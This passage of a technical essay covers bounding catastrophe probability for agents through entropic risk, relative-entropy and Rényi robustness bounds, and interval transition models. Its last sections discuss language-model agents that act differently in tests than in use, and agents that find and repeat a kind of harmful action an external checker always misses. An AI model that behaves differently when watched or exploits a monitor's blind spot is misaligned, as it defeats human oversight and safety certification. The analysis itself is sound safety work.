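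*Risk Estimation in a Markov Cost Process* (Thoppe, Prashanth and Bhat, 2023) shows that estimating two other measures of risk, the variance and the conditional value-at-risk of a discounted cost, to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, with no exponential factor. For conditional value-at-risk, however, the paper's error bound is inversely proportional to the fraction of worst runs considered, so rare events still require many runs. Going from the worst one per cent to the worst one in a million multiplies the number of runs needed for the same error bound by 10⁸.

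### The worst model at a price

Suppose now that the certifier has a model P, but the true distribution over runs is some other Q. The relative entropy D(Q‖P) measures the error in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is infinite if Q allows runs that P rules out. The Donsker–Varadhan formula, which *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) states in general form, becomes for the accumulated cost

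ρ(θ) = max over Q of { E_Q[C] − D(Q‖P)/θ }.

The entropic risk is the highest score an opponent could achieve by replacing the model with any other, where the score is the average cost under the new model minus a penalty of 1/θ for each nat of KL divergence from the original. A larger θ reduces the penalty for the same change.

The proof takes one line. The identity for relative entropy from the discussion of tilting, divided by θ and rearranged, reads

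E_Q[C] − D(Q‖P)/θ = ρ(θ) − D(Q‖P_θ)/θ.

The last term reaches its minimum of zero when Q is the tilted distribution, so the opponent's best choice is the tilted distribution and the maximum is ρ(θ).

So if the model is wrong by at most κ nats, the true average cost is at most ρ(θ) + κ/θ for every θ. For the 100-step agent with κ = 0.1, the best θ gives an upper bound of 1.48 on the true average cost, compared with an average of 1 under the model. Moharrami and colleagues cite this robustness as a reason to train agents with an exponential cost, because the conditions agents meet in use often differ from those in training.

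The guarantee fails when M(θ) is infinite for every positive θ, one of the cases that *Measuring Model Risk* (2013) calls pathological. For example, a heavy-tailed cost that reaches x with probability 1/x³ has an average of 1.5, but for any κ above zero, models within κ nats of it can have arbitrarily large averages.

### Why the tail is less robust than the average

The Donsker–Varadhan guarantee concerns average cost, and a certifier wants the probability of catastrophe. Let p be that probability under the model and q the true one. Grouping runs into catastrophes and the rest cannot increase relative entropy, so an error of at most κ nats implies

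q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ κ.

With p = 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ and κ = 0.1, the largest possible q is about 0.011, so a nominal risk of one in two million can be a true risk of more than one in a hundred. Making p a thousand times smaller lowers the largest possible q only to 0.0065.

A small relative-entropy budget allows such a large increase because relative entropy averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Multiplying the probability of every catastrophic run by 21,000 adds only about 10 to the logarithm, and only in 1.1 per cent of runs.

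An error of the same total size raises the probability of catastrophe much less when it is spread evenly across the steps. If every step of the 100-step agent costs 1 with probability 0.0148 instead of 0.01, the relative entropy over the whole run is again about 0.1 nats, but the true probability of catastrophe rises from 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ to only 2.6 × 10⁻⁶.

The worst case is easy to detect, since 400 test runs would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one failure. But ruling out smaller versions of it takes many more runs. To keep the true probability below 3 × 10⁻⁶ when the model gives 5.3 × 10⁻⁷, the model's error would have to be below about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ nats. A million runs without a failure would support the same bound without any model.

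*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) accordingly recommends relative entropy for ordinary averages and a different measure for rare events. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) and *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) develop the idea. Rényi divergence of order α is, up to a constant factor, the logarithm of E_P[(Q/P)^α]. For α above 1 it punishes large ratios much more severely than relative entropy does. By Hölder's inequality,

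q ≤ p^(1 − 1/α) · (E_P[(Q/P)^α])^(1/α).

For the evenly spread error and α = 6, the average on the right is about 630 and the inequality gives q ≤ 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, close to the true value of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. For the concentrated error, the same average is above 10²³. Using the inequality requires justifying a limit on E_P[(Q/P)^α], and test runs provide almost no information about Q/P in a part of the distribution that they never reach.

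### Worst transition probabilities at every step

A more practical remedy limits the error step by step. For each state and action, the certifier states a range for every transition probability, such as 0.008 to 0.0148, and the backward recursion uses the worst choice within the ranges:

V(s) = exp(θc(s,a)) · max Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

To maximise the sum, each next state first gets its lowest allowed probability. The remaining probability then goes to the states in descending order of V, with each filled to its upper limit before the next gets any. If three next states have values 1, 3 and 9 and ranges 0.7–0.9, 0.08–0.2 and 0.02–0.1, the worst-case probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the weighted sum is 2.2.

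The supermartingale proof for certificates still holds, so the bound applies to any true process whose transition probabilities stay within the ranges, even if they vary over time or depend on the past. For the 100-step agent with a range up to 0.0148, the smallest such bound is 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. A budget of 0.1 nats for the whole run allowed a risk of about one per cent, because the entire change could be concentrated on catastrophic runs. Ranges at each step prevent that. They also exclude the agent with block failures, because its next step is certain to fail once a block has started failing.

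The resulting bound is looser, here about 33 times the one for the original model. If one uncertain quantity, such as a sensor's failure rate, affects many states, the recursion lets it take a different value in each, which is more pessimistic still. Choosing a policy also becomes a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities. Baier and colleagues show that neither side's strategy needs memory in such games when rewards are non-negative. Their approximation method takes polynomial time for decision processes with small rewards, but for games they show only that polynomial space is enough.

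Obtaining the ranges is the harder part. Suppose a model has 10,000 state-action pairs and the certifier samples each pair 1,000 times. For all the ranges to hold at once with 95 per cent confidence, each may fail with probability at most 0.000005. A transition that never appeared in the 1,000 samples could then still have a probability as high as 1.2 per cent. If that transition leads to catastrophe and the agent faces it at each of 100 steps, the bound cannot be below 70 per cent. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 1.2 billion samples per pair. Only outside knowledge, such as a physical reason why the transition cannot happen, avoids the need for so many samples.

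### Agents without a transition model

Nobody has a verified transition model for a language-model agent that browses the web, runs code and writes to people. The agent's next action depends on a long text and billions of parameters, and what happens next depends on websites and other people. A simulator fitted to the agent's logs is an estimated model, and it is least reliable for events missing from the logs.

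For the whole agent, the remaining option is to count catastrophes in test runs. If N independent runs produce none, the probability of catastrophe is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence, so a bound of one in a million takes three million clean runs. The test tasks must come from the same distribution as those in use, and the count must restart whenever the language model, its instructions or its tools change. The agent must also behave the same way in tests as in use. If it can tell the two apart, the test runs may come from the wrong distribution, and adding more runs won't correct that.

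The exponential bound may still apply to a part of the system that engineers understand, if they have a certificate for that part that covers every available action. Suppose software outside the agent checks each of its 100 actions in a run, and lets a harmful one through with probability at most 0.01, whatever has happened before. The number of harmful actions that get through then has an exponential moment no larger than that of the 100-step agent, so the probability that ten or more get through is at most 5.3 × 10⁻⁷.

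The words "whatever has happened before" are hard to justify. A test on varied harmful actions might show that the checker misses one in a hundred. If the checker always misses the same kind of action, an agent that finds that kind can repeat it, and all 100 harmful actions get through.
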